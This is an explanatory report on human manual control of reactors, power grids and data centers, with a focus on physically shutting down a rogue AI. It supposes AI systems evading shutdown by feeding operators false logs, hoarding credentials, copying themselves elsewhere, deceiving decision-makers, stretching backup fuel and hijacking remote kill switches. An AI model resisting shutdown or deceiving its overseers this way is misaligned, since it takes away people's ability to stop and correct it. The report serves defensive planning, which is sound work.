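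Passive cooling moves heat without pumps. In a pressurized-water reactor, hot water rises from the core to the steam generators, gives up its heat and sinks back. This can continue after every pump has stopped, as long as the reactor keeps its coolant and the steam generators have water to boil. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours without operators or outside electricity, partly with water from a tank above the containment building.

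Some passive cooling systems still need valves to open before they can work. Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had a condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps. When the 2011 tsunami cut the plant's electricity, the valves between the reactor and the condenser were largely shut, and the fuel began to melt within hours. For each passive system, it helps to know which valves have to open, what position they take when power fails, and whether a person can reach them.

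### The heat that no switch can stop

Splitting uranium leaves radioactive fragments that keep releasing heat as they decay. A common approximation for this decay heat is:

P = 0.066 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here P₀ is the reactor's power before shutdown, t is the number of seconds since shutdown, and T is the number of seconds it ran beforehand. The table applies the formula to a reactor that ran for a year at 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough to generate about 1,000 megawatts of electricity.

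| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Cold water it could boil away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6.4% | 190 megawatts | 270 tonnes an hour |
| 1 hour | 1.1% | 32 megawatts | 45 tonnes an hour |
| 1 day | 0.5% | 14 megawatts | 20 tonnes an hour |

These figures are approximate, and more detailed methods put the heat after an hour nearer 40 megawatts. The heat released over the first day is enough to boil away about 640 tonnes of water. The heat falls quickly at first and then slowly, so the crew's work is hardest early on but has to continue beyond the first day.

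Pressurized-water reactors usually have a backup pump that sends water to the steam generators. The pump runs on steam produced there by the reactor's heat, so it needs no electric motor. At many plants, trained staff can adjust the pump and release excess steam by hand.

| Cooling function | What people can do | How long it can last |
|---|---|---|
| Move heat from the core to the steam generators | Leave the water to circulate by itself | As long as coolant stays in the reactor; leaking pump seals can end it |
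| Feed the steam generators | Adjust the steam-driven pump beside the machine | About half a day at most from a 400-tonne tank, longer with refills |
| Release steam | Turn handwheels on the relief valves, if fitted | As long as people can reach the valves and work in the heat |
| Read water levels and pressures | Use battery-powered gauges, then portable meters | Often 4 to 8 hours on the plant's batteries; longer if the crew switches off other equipment |
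| Supply water at low pressure | Lower the pressure, then connect a portable diesel pump | As long as fuel, water and relief crews arrive |

At Fukushima's Unit 2, a similar steam-driven pump ran for about 70 hours, mostly without the electricity that normally controlled it. The fuel melted after the pump stopped. Nobody had planned for it to run that way, so counting on 70 hours elsewhere would be unwise.

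Without computers, a prepared crew could plausibly cool a reactor of this type for half a day to a few days with the supplies on site. After that, they would need deliveries. An AI system that couldn't operate the valves might still be able to cancel a fuel order or send the tanker to the wrong place, so fuel and water stored on site are part of the manual backup.

A gas-fired plant has no decay heat, but its turbines still need care after the fuel stops. A heavy rotor can take many minutes to slow down, and its bearings need oil throughout. The accident that Freeman and colleagues scored, which cost $12 million to repair, happened because neither backup oil pump started. After a large rotor stops, the crew may also have to turn it slowly while it cools, or it can bend.

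### A checklist for an assessor

The staff should demonstrate each control or produce a recent test record, because a drawing shows only what the designer intended. Where a live test would be dangerous, they can test the parts separately during a planned shutdown.

| Check | Nuclear plant | Gas-fired plant |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping by hand | Does the manual trip reach the breakers through wires alone? Can someone also open them at their cabinets? | Can one person close the main fuel valve by hand? Does that cut off every unit, including any that can burn oil? |
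| A second way to stop | Can people cut the rod magnets' supply upstream, or start boron injection locally? | Is there another hand-operated valve upstream, and who controls access to it? |
| Turbine overspeed | Is there still a mechanical trip? If not, who can change the electronic limit? | The same questions, for each gas and steam turbine |
| After the stop | Can the crew run the steam-driven pump and release steam without computers? How many tonnes of water are on site? | Can the crew start the emergency oil pump from a local switch? Will its battery outlast the slowdown? Can they turn the rotor by hand? |
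| Trustworthy readings | Which gauges for water level, pressure and temperature connect directly to their sensors? | Which gauges for shaft speed, oil pressure and gas pressure do so? |
| Staying stopped | Can staff lock the trip breakers open without disabling the cooling? | Can staff lock the fuel valve shut and take away the key? |
| Proof that it works | When did staff last test each trip device separately? | When did someone last close the fuel valve fully? |
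| People | Can the night shift do all this at once, using paper procedures? | Can the night shift do so, or does the plant rely on people who work elsewhere? |

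## Running the electricity grid by hand

A power plant that its crew can run without computers is of little use to a city unless people can also switch the lines between them by hand. Grid operators normally switch lines from a control room, through the supervisory control system. Without that system, they have to send crews to the substations, talk to them by phone or radio, and match supply to demand with far fewer measurements.

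Losing the control system doesn't cut anyone's power by itself, because breakers stay as they are and current keeps flowing until a fault, a person or a command changes something. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*, an early analysis by a security training company, mentions many such losses that caused no outage. Problems start when a storm brings down a line and nobody sees it on a screen, or when an intruder starts opening breakers.

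### When operators can't trust their screens

Operators can deal with missing data more easily than with false data. In *The ‘MacGyver Project’*, Kauffman reports that Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned US utilities, has warned that an intelligent adversary may obscure data until operators doubt their own sensors. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, recommends planning for worse in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which tells owners to write contingency plans that assume the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process".

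Operators can check a reading on the screen by phoning someone at the substation and comparing it with the gauge there. If the two differ, the crew should cut the remote-control path before switching anything, or an intruder may undo each step. Turning the selector switch to "local" cuts the path if the switch is hardwired. Otherwise someone has to disconnect the communications equipment, which also stops any accurate readings from that site.

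Digital protective relays are harder to deal with, because a relay that an intruder has reprogrammed can trip its breaker without a network connection. A technician can disconnect the relay's trip output, but the line then loses that relay's protection against short circuits. Crews would need to know which lines have a second, independent relay.

### Switching by voice and paper

In 2017, FERC, the US federal energy regulator, published a study of how utilities would recover from a blackout without their control systems. Its staff worked with NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. The utilities' plans broadly work like this:

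1. The control room sends crews to the substations that matter most, such as those next to large power plants.
2. Each crew reports breaker positions, voltages, damage and the state of the station's battery.
3. Staff mark all this on paper diagrams. Some utilities assign people to track the state of the grid with colored pins.
4. An operator reads out one switching instruction. The crew carries it out and reports the result.
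5. Once the switching at a site is finished, less specialized staff may take over the gauges so that the skilled crew can move on.

Some work only gets slower, while other work becomes impractical.

| Task | With the control system | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Open or close a distant breaker | Seconds | A drive and a phone call |
| Read a substation's voltage | Every few seconds to a minute | When somebody reads the gauge |
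| Predict what would overload if another line failed | Software recalculates it continually | Engineers use old studies, or a model they update every few hours |
| Send small corrections to many generators | Every few seconds | Not feasible by phone |

According to FERC, substation meters generally show amperes while control centers work in megawatts, so control room operators also have to convert the readings using reference tables.

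### Balancing supply and demand

Alternating current in North America runs at 60 cycles a second. When customers draw more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. A governor on each turbine senses this and admits more steam, gas or water. The utilities in the FERC study would rely on the power plants' staff and equipment to control frequency, and would get updates from the plants by phone.

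After a widespread blackout, operators have to rebuild the grid in pieces called islands. A generator that can start without outside power energizes a line to the next plant, and operators then reconnect customers in blocks. In each island, one generator adjusts its output to hold the frequency steady, and each new block must draw no more power than that generator can add. A neighborhood that normally uses 20 megawatts could be too much for a generator with 30 megawatts to spare, because heaters and refrigerators all start together after hours without power.

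Specially trained staff join islands at chosen substations once the two sides are in step. FERC found that utilities might delay joining them if they were unsure whether an attack was over. Separate islands have less reserve to share, but a second attack is less likely to black out everything at once.

The governor may itself be a computer. If the main generator's digital controls failed, the utilities planned to use another generator or rely on another island. That plan works for a single failure, but it would be much weaker against an AI system that could disable the same model of governor at several plants. Two digital safeguards on one reactor can fail together for the same reason.

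### What the FERC study supports

All eight utilities in the study said they could carry out their restoration plans without the control system, though more slowly. They thought full recovery from a widespread blackout could take more than a day even with the system working.

This is encouraging, but it mostly reflects what the utilities believed about themselves. FERC's team relied on documents, discussions and site visits, and did not run a live test. The eight utilities were volunteers, and the team had picked them partly for their competence and their experience of blackouts and severe storms. Most had never included the loss of the control system in their restoration exercises. The few that had found gaps. For example, they needed security escorts for crews and refresher training for people doing unfamiliar jobs.

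The manual plans also rely heavily on computers. Most of the utilities track reserves in a spreadsheet, and some get voltage readings by connecting to digital relays. Mass alerts to staff mostly go through outside companies' systems. These tools are sensible choices after a hurricane, but any of them could be a source of false information if an AI system had taken over the utility's network. FERC lists one useful precaution, a laminated copy of the reserve spreadsheet. A good drill would require staff to work without their laptops as well as without the control system.

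### Ukraine, December 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on December 23, 2015, intruders started opening breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. The attacks came within 30 minutes of each other and affected about 225,000 customers, according to CISA's account, which is based on interviews with staff. The intruders worked through the companies' own control software. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that operators watched the cursors move across their screens. At least 27 substations went offline, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS and E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing center.

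The intruders also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped computers and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the control room could not have closed the breakers even if its screens had worked. They flooded a call center with thousands of calls. Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025) reports that they interfered with the backup power for a telephone exchange, which made it much harder for responders to talk to each other.

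The hand controls at the substations still worked, so crews drove out, switched the equipment from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers. One company restored power to all its customers by 6:56 p.m., and the others took up to about six hours. E&E News credits the recovery to manual controls left over from the Soviet era and the crews who used them.

Manual operation continued long after the blackout ended. CISA's alert from February 2016 describes all three companies as still operating under constraints. A WIRED article from March, reposted by Low (2016), reports that 16 substations still did not respond to remote commands and that workers were controlling their breakers by hand. So a regional network can be run by hand for months, at least when the rest of the country's grid is intact.

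Ukraine's crews had several advantages that others might lack. They were reconnecting to a live grid, so they didn't have to rebuild one. The weather was unusually mild, and SANS and E-ISAC rate the outage as small on a national scale. The intruders had not wrecked the breakers or transformers. They had also disabled the communication devices, which probably left them unable to reopen breakers the crews had closed, but utilities can't count on attackers doing that.

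SANS warned at the time that utilities more dependent on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Fairley attributes the quick recovery to Ukraine's fairly limited automation. The three companies had automated enough for an intruder to open breakers remotely, but they had kept the manual handles and the people who knew how to use them. A utility can choose to have both remote control and manual operation, though it has to keep paying for both.

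### How far 40 crews can go

The following example is illustrative. A utility has 200 substations and 40 crews, and each visit takes an hour, including the drive. One round of switching takes:

200 substations × 1 hour ÷ 40 crews = 5 hours

If half the crews are gone, the round takes 10 hours. Suppose that a phone failure doubles the time per visit, because each crew has to drive to a meeting point for its next instruction. The round then also takes 10 hours, or 20 if half the crews are gone too.

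The last column of the table uses a figure from the FERC study, in which substation batteries typically lasted at least eight hours. In a blackout nothing recharges them. Once a battery is flat, the electrical trip and close circuits, the relays and many of the gauges stop working.

| Situation | Crews | Hours per visit | Hours per round | Substations visited within 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
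| All crews, working phones | 40 | 1 | 5 | 200 |
| Half the crews gone | 20 | 1 | 10 | 160 |
| Phones fail | 40 | 2 | 10 | 160 |
| Both | 20 | 2 | 20 | 80 |

With both problems, crews would not reach 120 substations before the batteries there might run out. Crews can make a battery last longer by switching off equipment they don't need, but only after they arrive. Some of the utilities had installed generators at the substations most important for restoration.

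Even the first row is optimistic. Most of the utilities in the FERC study planned 12-hour shifts, with a limit of 16 hours in an emergency. If the 40 crews are the whole workforce, only 20 can be on duty at any time during round-the-clock work, and a round takes 10 hours even with nobody missing. Restoration also usually requires more than one visit to some sites. Three full rounds would take 15 hours in the best case and 60 in the worst.

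FERC found that crews might not have to visit every substation, and some utilities had already listed the ones to visit first. If 40 of the 200 substations are enough to connect the main power plants and the most important customers, 40 crews can reach them all in the first hour and could stay to monitor them. If the crews instead rotated among all 200, a substation's readings could be five hours old before anyone returned, compared with a minute or less on a working control system.

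Losing the phones does more harm than the table shows. To reconnect customers, the substation crew, the control room and the power plant's staff have to coordinate while the frequency is changing, which they can't do from a meeting point. Without phones, they could reconnect very small blocks of customers at times agreed in advance, but nobody could tell the crew to stop if the generator had trouble carrying the load.

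The utilities had several ways to communicate, and those that used radio or other wireless systems for their crews owned those systems. They worried that mobile networks would be overloaded and that satellite phones would not have enough capacity. An assessor should check whether the crews' radios still work when the computers that manage the radio network are off.

How long people could keep running the grid by hand depends on basic needs such as food, shelter and fuel. FERC notes that most substations outside cities lack food, water and toilets, and that nearby hotels may have no power either. One utility pointed out that a fuel contract is useless if the depot's pumps have no electricity, or if the trucks are stuck behind an electric garage door. Neither Ukraine's experience nor the FERC study shows that people could run a large transmission grid by hand for weeks.

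### Poland, December 2025

On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, an attacker damaged control equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The grid operators lost communication with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams. The farms kept generating, and the national grid stayed stable. Analyses cited in the report indicate that the grid would have stayed stable even if all the affected farms had stopped.

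The farms kept producing power, so nobody had to restore their output by hand. But the operators could no longer reduce a farm's output or disconnect it remotely. They would have had to send somebody, since substations of this kind are typically unmanned. In two cases the attacker had also disabled protective relays, so a crew would have needed to check whether the farm was still safe to run.

The attacker also tried to erase computers at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked the attempt. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes an attack that succeeded at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. At around 7:00 a.m., the attacker stopped the plant's industrial controllers and locked them with a password. The steam turbine and the plant's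 water treatment system shut down.

About half an hour later, the staff began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading saved copies of the programs. The attacker stayed in the network until about 10:10, so much of this work may have overlapped with the attack. The outage was short, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

CERT Polska does not describe anyone running the turbine by hand. The plant recovered because its staff could get to the controllers and had backups to load. This is good evidence for keeping people on site, but weaker evidence for manual operation. If the attacker had kept relocking the controllers, the staff might have been left with only the equipment they could operate without them.

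The staff did not know they were under attack and first assumed that one of the contractors doing maintenance that day had made a mistake. Resetting the controllers erased their logs, which slowed the investigation. A manual procedure should therefore work regardless of the cause, which the crew may not learn for months.

The attacker had reached the heating plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with both sites so that people could supervise the grid. CERT Polska found that similar configurations were common in Poland, and it recommends that plants treat such networks as no more trustworthy than the internet.

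### A law, and what came of it

US senators Jim Risch and Angus King used the Ukrainian blackout to argue for older technology. In June 2016, they introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which proposed a two-year pilot program at the national laboratories to look for new kinds of weakness in grid controls and study analog devices that could isolate the most critical systems. According to Power Magazine's *Senators Renew Push for Return to Analog in Grid Cybersecurity Bill*, the sponsors also wanted to consider replacing some automation with manual procedures.

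The first bill stalled after a hearing. The senators reintroduced it in January 2017, and both chambers passed versions in the summer of 2019. It became law as Section 5726 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020.

The task force produced mostly documents. The Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists a national strategy for building security into engineering, a searchable table of more than 75 standards, a reference design for grid control networks, and 20 categories of weakness in industrial controls. The strategy came out in June 2022, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)*. In December 2025, the department's page still listed the final report as coming soon.

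These may well help engineers design better systems, but the law did not return the grid to manual operation. The department's list of main products includes no tested analog device and no requirement that utilities keep hand controls.

Some grid experts had doubts from the start. Rob Manning of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, told Power Magazine that today's grid is far more complex than the one that analog devices once controlled. Manning expected that adding such devices would have unintended consequences and compromise newer abilities, such as integrating renewable energy. Robert M. Lee, who runs the security firm Dragos, supported the idea but warned against treating it as a "silver bullet", because attackers can still use a utility's own systems against it, as they did in Ukraine.

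Manning's objection is strongest for a grid with a lot of wind and solar power. Output from hundreds of sites can change with the weather in minutes, and operators can't phone them all. The objection is much weaker against keeping the hand controls that substations already have, since these can sit unused while the digital system runs the grid. Keeping them requires spending on maintenance and training.

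No control design can protect the grid from physical attack. The Washington Examiner's *Senators want to go low-tech to improve electrical grid security* (2017) points out that the bill did nothing about attacks like the 2013 shooting at a California substation, which disabled 17 transformers.

### Keeping the handles

In June 2017, ESCC, a council of US electricity executives that works with the government, described a project called Supplemental Operating Strategies. The project followed the attack in Ukraine and GridEx III, a November 2015 exercise with more than 360 organizations. The council asked experts to work out "extraordinary measures", including manual operation and deliberately splitting the grid, so that nobody would be considering them for the first time during an emergency.

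*Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), published by the North American Transmission Forum (NATF), a group of transmission companies, deals with the loss of both the main and backup control systems. It calls its approach a "spare tire", a temporary way to keep operating until the control systems are restored.

People in the industry also call the wider effort the MacGyver Project, after the television hero who improvised his way out of trouble. It aims partly to keep "pistol grip" handles, the hand-operated switches that open or close circuits at a substation. Kauffman reports Aaronson as saying the country must "make sure we don't lose" the ability to switch circuits by hand. Kauffman doesn't say how many substations still have the handles.

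It should also check what each handle does. A pistol grip usually sends battery current to the breaker's trip or close coil, so it works without the network for as long as the battery lasts. On a renovated panel, though, it may only signal a digital relay. The crew can test this during a planned outage by switching the relay off and turning the handle.

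## Cutting power to a data center and keeping it off

If a utility crew opens the breaker that feeds a data center, the computers inside will usually keep running. Outages are so expensive for data centers that designers put a backup behind almost every switch that could interrupt the power. Each backup is an obstacle to someone trying to stop an AI system there, and some act automatically in milliseconds.

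### From the utility's breaker to the racks

Power typically reaches the building through the utility's breaker and then the site's own main breaker. A transfer switch connects the building to whichever source is working, the grid or the site's diesel generators. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over when the incoming power fails. Distribution panels divide the current among the racks, the cabinets that hold the computers.

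If someone opens the utility's breaker, this usually happens:

1. The UPS detects the drop in voltage and feeds the computers from its batteries.
2. A controller starts the diesel generators, often within about ten seconds.
3. The transfer switch disconnects the dead grid supply and connects the generators.
4. The generators power the building and recharge the batteries.

According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the batteries only have to last through a brief disturbance or until a generator starts. Some sites instead use a rotary UPS, where a heavy flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, says in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the site usually "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

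Layouts vary, but an assessor can expect something like this:

| Point | Who can open it by hand | What may restore power automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's breaker | A utility crew | The site's batteries, then its generators; the breaker may also reclose |
| Site's main breaker | The site's electricians | Batteries, then generators |
| Transfer switch | The electricians, if it has a manual handle | Its controller, which looks for a live source |
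| Generators | Technicians, using stop buttons or fuel valves | Spare generators |
| UPS | Technicians, at its output and battery breakers | A bypass that connects the computers straight to the incoming supply |
| Distribution panel | Electricians in or near the computer room | A second panel, since many servers have two power supplies |
| Rack | Anyone who can reach its plugs | A battery inside the rack, if it has one |

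It is easy to overlook the bypass, which keeps the computers running if the UPS fails. Switching the UPS off at its front panel may activate the bypass instead of cutting power to the computers.

Whether a crew can switch off every UPS by hand depends largely on the type. NERC gives a typical size of 2 to 5 megawatts for a central unit, so a 100-megawatt site would need 20 to 50 of them, not counting spares. If each took three minutes to switch off, three technicians could switch off 50 in under an hour. Some sites instead use small units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. A 100-megawatt site would need at least 25,000 of those, so the crew would have to cut the power upstream and wait for the batteries to run down.

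### Two accidental tests in Virginia

On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Data centers drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power. NERC found that the data centers' own controls, not the utility's equipment, had disconnected all of this load.

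Some of these controls count voltage disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, switch the site to backup power until a person reconnects it to the grid. In one incident, about 1,260 megawatts of demand disconnected at the third voltage dip and stayed off the grid for hours.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, in the data center districts outside Washington. Early reports put it at just over 3 gigawatts. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives about 3.8 gigawatts, the most that PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, had ever experienced.

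Dominion, the local utility, traced the event to a wire that had pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the sleeve overheat. Most of the load left the grid within half a minute. The drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which pushed more data centers onto backup power about a minute later. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

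The two events show that a whole district of data centers can leave the grid within two minutes and keep running on its own power. Neither event tested a deliberate shutdown. The grid was still available, and neither event is known to have used up any data center's fuel.

They also point to two risks of disconnecting data centers on purpose. Cutting off several large sites at once would disturb the grid, so the grid operator should know beforehand and preferably disconnect them in stages. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, one data center also fed current back into the damaged line, so a crew that has opened the utility's breaker can't assume that the wires on the data center's side are dead.

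### Minutes or days

The following example is illustrative. A site's batteries last five minutes, and its tanks hold enough fuel for 48 hours at full load. If the site's demand falls to a quarter, the fuel lasts:

48 hours ÷ 0.25 = 192 hours, or eight days

| Share of full load | Fuel lasts | Batteries last, if the generators can't start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 days | 5 minutes |
| 50% | 4 days | 10 minutes |
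| 25% | 8 days | 20 minutes |
| 10% | 20 days | 50 minutes |

The fuel figures somewhat overstate how long the generators could run, because diesel engines are less efficient at low load. An engine at a quarter of its capacity might burn 30% as much fuel as at full load, which would reduce eight days to under seven. Staff or software could avoid most of this waste by running a few generators near full load and leaving the rest off, as long as the generators share their fuel.

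An AI system that controlled the site's scheduling software could make the fuel last longer in the same way, by shutting down everyone else's work and running only its own. Tanker deliveries would extend the time further, so whoever cuts the grid supply also has to stop the tankers.

The two right-hand columns show the main reason the generators matter. Opening the utility's breaker alone leaves the computers running for days, but if somebody has already disabled the generators, the computers stop in minutes.

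### Sites that make their own power

Some new data centers barely use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports on 12 projects that would get most of their power on site, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. *Clean energy's role in the AI transformation* (Haq, 2026) cites data showing that developers had proposed over 115 gigawatts of off-grid gas plants for data centers by October 2026, more than PJM's entire demand of about 100 gigawatts on the morning of the July event.

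At a gas-powered site, the closest equivalent to the utility's breaker is the gas supply valve. One person may be able to close it, and gas is harder to store in quantity than diesel, so a site with no other power source would stop fairly soon. But many sites will have another source. Axios reported that a small off-grid data center in Virginia ran on diesel generators when its turbines went down for 24 hours in July 2026.

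Large off-grid sites can have several more layers of backup power. *Dark Gigawatts*, by the infrastructure risk firm Occam Edge, describes UPS units that respond in under a second, plant-scale batteries that respond within seconds, and spare turbines that take over within minutes. An assessor has to find a manual shutoff for each. There may also be no utility that can cut power from outside, so the shutdown depends entirely on people who can get into the site.

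### The emergency power-off button

An emergency power-off button cuts power to an entire computer room, including power from the UPS. It exists mainly so that firefighters don't have to work around live equipment.

US rules don't require every data center to have an emergency power-off button. The National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt in various editions, has a special article for computer rooms. It allows more convenient wiring, for example under a raised floor, if the room meets several conditions. One condition is a way to disconnect all the computer equipment, with controls that people can easily reach in a fire. An owner who wires the room under the ordinary rules can leave the button out.

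The code also lets owners of critical computer systems omit the button if they meet several other conditions, including having an approved procedure for cutting the power and qualified staff who are always available to advise emergency responders. This may be better than a button for human custody, since somebody at the site has to know how to turn everything off.

Operators avoid the button because one press stops every computer in the room. People have pressed it by mistake, sometimes thinking that it would open the door, and faulty wiring can set it off too. Where a site still has one, these questions are worth asking:

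- Does it cover the whole building or a single room?
- Does it open both power feeds and disconnect the UPS batteries?
- Do its wires go directly to the breakers, or through a building-management computer?
- Does it need a working control battery, as a breaker's trip coil does?
- Can anyone restore the power remotely afterwards?

Recent editions of the code also require a shutdown control outside the room or enclosure of all but small generators. The control must disable the starting circuits and keep the generator off until someone mechanically resets the control. Older sites may not have one. Where one exists, an assessor should check whether it stops the engine directly or through a digital controller.

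### Shutting a site down by hand

Trained staff with access to the whole site could shut it down in this order:

1. Unplug the network cables where they enter the building, along with any wireless links.
2. Stop the generators, prevent them from restarting, and close their fuel valves.
3. Open the main breaker on every grid supply and lock it open.
4. Open the output, bypass and battery breakers on each UPS, or wait for the batteries to run down.
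5. Walk through the computer rooms to confirm that the racks are off, then keep the keys and guard the breakers.

The network comes first because a system that detects a power failure might try to copy itself elsewhere. Disabling the generators before opening the main breakers keeps the generators from starting when the grid supply is cut. The last step matters because a control-room display might show the racks as off when they are still on.

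A sudden shutdown can corrupt data and damage equipment, and it affects every customer in the building. Large battery systems also stay dangerous after their breakers open. Operators should therefore write the procedure for their own site, print it and practice as much of it as they can during maintenance.

### Brown University's ladder

Staff who are willing to shut down their own site generally don't need a government order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines what US authorities could do if nobody at the site would shut it down. It arranges the possible responses as a six-rung ladder.

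| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI system | Developer, or the company deploying the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it from the network and revoke its passwords and other credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has credentials that no person knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
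| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, the data center's landlord | Too many companies are involved, and one missed connection is enough |
| 6 | Disconnect it from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

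Colgan and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that a mid-sized firm has adapted for commercial hacking. The agent runs on rented machines in a shared data center. Over several weeks, it breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments. The first rung fails because the agent feeds the firm false logs. The second fails because the agent has created so many credentials that nobody has a full list. The third fails because the developer licensed out the underlying model and has no control over the agent.

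A capable AI system could deliberately cause several of these failures, for instance by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown. The shutdown measures can therefore fail together, like the digital safeguards at a chemical plant.

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the machines, backup power on site, and legal and institutional uncertainty. The machines may be hard to find because running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the sites that could run it are smaller, less visible and more numerous.

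The paper puts grid disconnection last because it is the least precise and most costly response, and calls it "at best a weak backstop". The fuel calculation supports this. Shutting down the facility from inside is more effective because people in the building can reach the generators and batteries. An order for the utility to cut power would be much more effective if it came with an order to enter the site.

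### What US law allows

The main legal finding of Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) is that neither federal nor state officials could quickly cut an AI system's power "within the law". It explains that the rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer in this kind of emergency, or cover cases where an event in one building could harm people thousands of miles away.

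*Allocating Electricity* (Klass and Owen, 2026) explains that US electricity law starts from the idea that utilities have a duty to serve every customer in their territory. Authorities might eventually get a court order to disconnect a data center, but an AI system running there could have copied itself elsewhere by then.

The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but officials have used them on data centers to relieve the grid rather than to shut down the computers. E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* describes an order from May 2026, when PJM expected extreme heat. PJM could tell data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort before cutting off other customers, and the computers could stay on throughout.

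The legal finding applies only to officials acting against a company's wishes. A data center operator can generally switch off its own equipment, subject to its contracts. Colgan and colleagues expect that in a civilizational emergency people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. The law matters most in cases like the hacking agent, which are serious but leave time for lawyers to object. Operators could prepare by writing a right to cut the power into their customers' contracts.

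### Choosing the smallest cut that works

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the options by level, from chips and buildings to networks and software. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch but may not own the AI system.

An action at any level can be narrow or broad. Someone could disconnect one chip or a whole data center at the physical level, or block one or many internet addresses at the network level. Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive action that would stop it is, who can carry it out, and how to confirm that it worked.

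In Brown's example, the narrowest power cut would be to unplug the racks that the firm rents. This spares the other customers, and no generator or UPS upstream can undo it, though a battery in the rack might delay the shutdown. It works only if staff know which racks to unplug. A landlord who rents out fixed racks can list them on paper, but a paper list won't work for a cloud provider whose software constantly moves work between machines, so staff there may have to shut down a much larger area.

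### Where the proposals stand

Most of the legal proposals concern who may order a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues criticize them for neglecting how anyone would carry it out. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) finds the proposals unclear even about who decides, what gets shut down and when a shutdown is justified.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in the summer of 2026, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. According to the German broadcaster DW, they would do this by disabling technical processes, not with a physical switch. Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that the bill was still in committee on September 15. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

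On September 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list the order among the recent proposals. It starts work on a switch but does not install one in a data center.

Texas already has a law on disconnecting large electricity users. Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, covers sites of 75 megawatts or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have the arrangements, and any equipment, needed for the grid operator's orders to cut demand to reach them during rolling blackouts. The law is meant to protect the grid, and a site with its own generators can keep computing after the utility disconnects it. A separate Texas rule, in force since August 2026, requires data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances like those in Virginia.

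The UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, as Hale reported in the TechRadar article *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

None of these measures requires a data center to have a human-only control. An owner could comply with all of them using software alone.

### A remote switch or a local one

A remote switch has a strong advantage in speed, since one command could reach many sites within seconds. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such procedures could stop an incident before anyone reached the building.

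But a remote switch is itself a computer system, so an AI system could break into it and block the shutdown command. A human attacker might instead use it to shut down data centers that hospitals and air traffic controllers depend on. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes mandatory switches, arguing that they would cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. This is overstated as a case against every kind of switch, but the risk of misuse is real for a remote switch that covers many sites.

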